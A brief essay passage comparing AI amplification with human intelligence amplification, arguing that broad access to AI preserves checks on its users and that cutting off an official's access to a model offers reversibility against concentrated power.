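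Sharing control of AI would preserve the checks on the people who use it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that when only a few people have a powerful technology, a bad minority may capture it, or its holders may become worse. If nearly everyone has it, the decent majority also becomes better at restraining the rest. This seems right for persuasion, surveillance and money, where others can respond with the same tools, but less convincing for weapons that do their damage before anyone can react. For those, organisations could instead require several people to approve each use.

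Supporters can also argue that AI amplification is reversible, because a company or court can cut off access to a model, while nobody can take back an inherited advantage in intelligence. This is an advantage over biological methods as long as someone else controls the access. 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to reinforce itself, because people who have it will use AI to protect their position. Some presidents have protected theirs without AI by removing their own term limits. The company or court would therefore need to be able to cut off an official's access without his consent and without relying on the AI workforce he directs.
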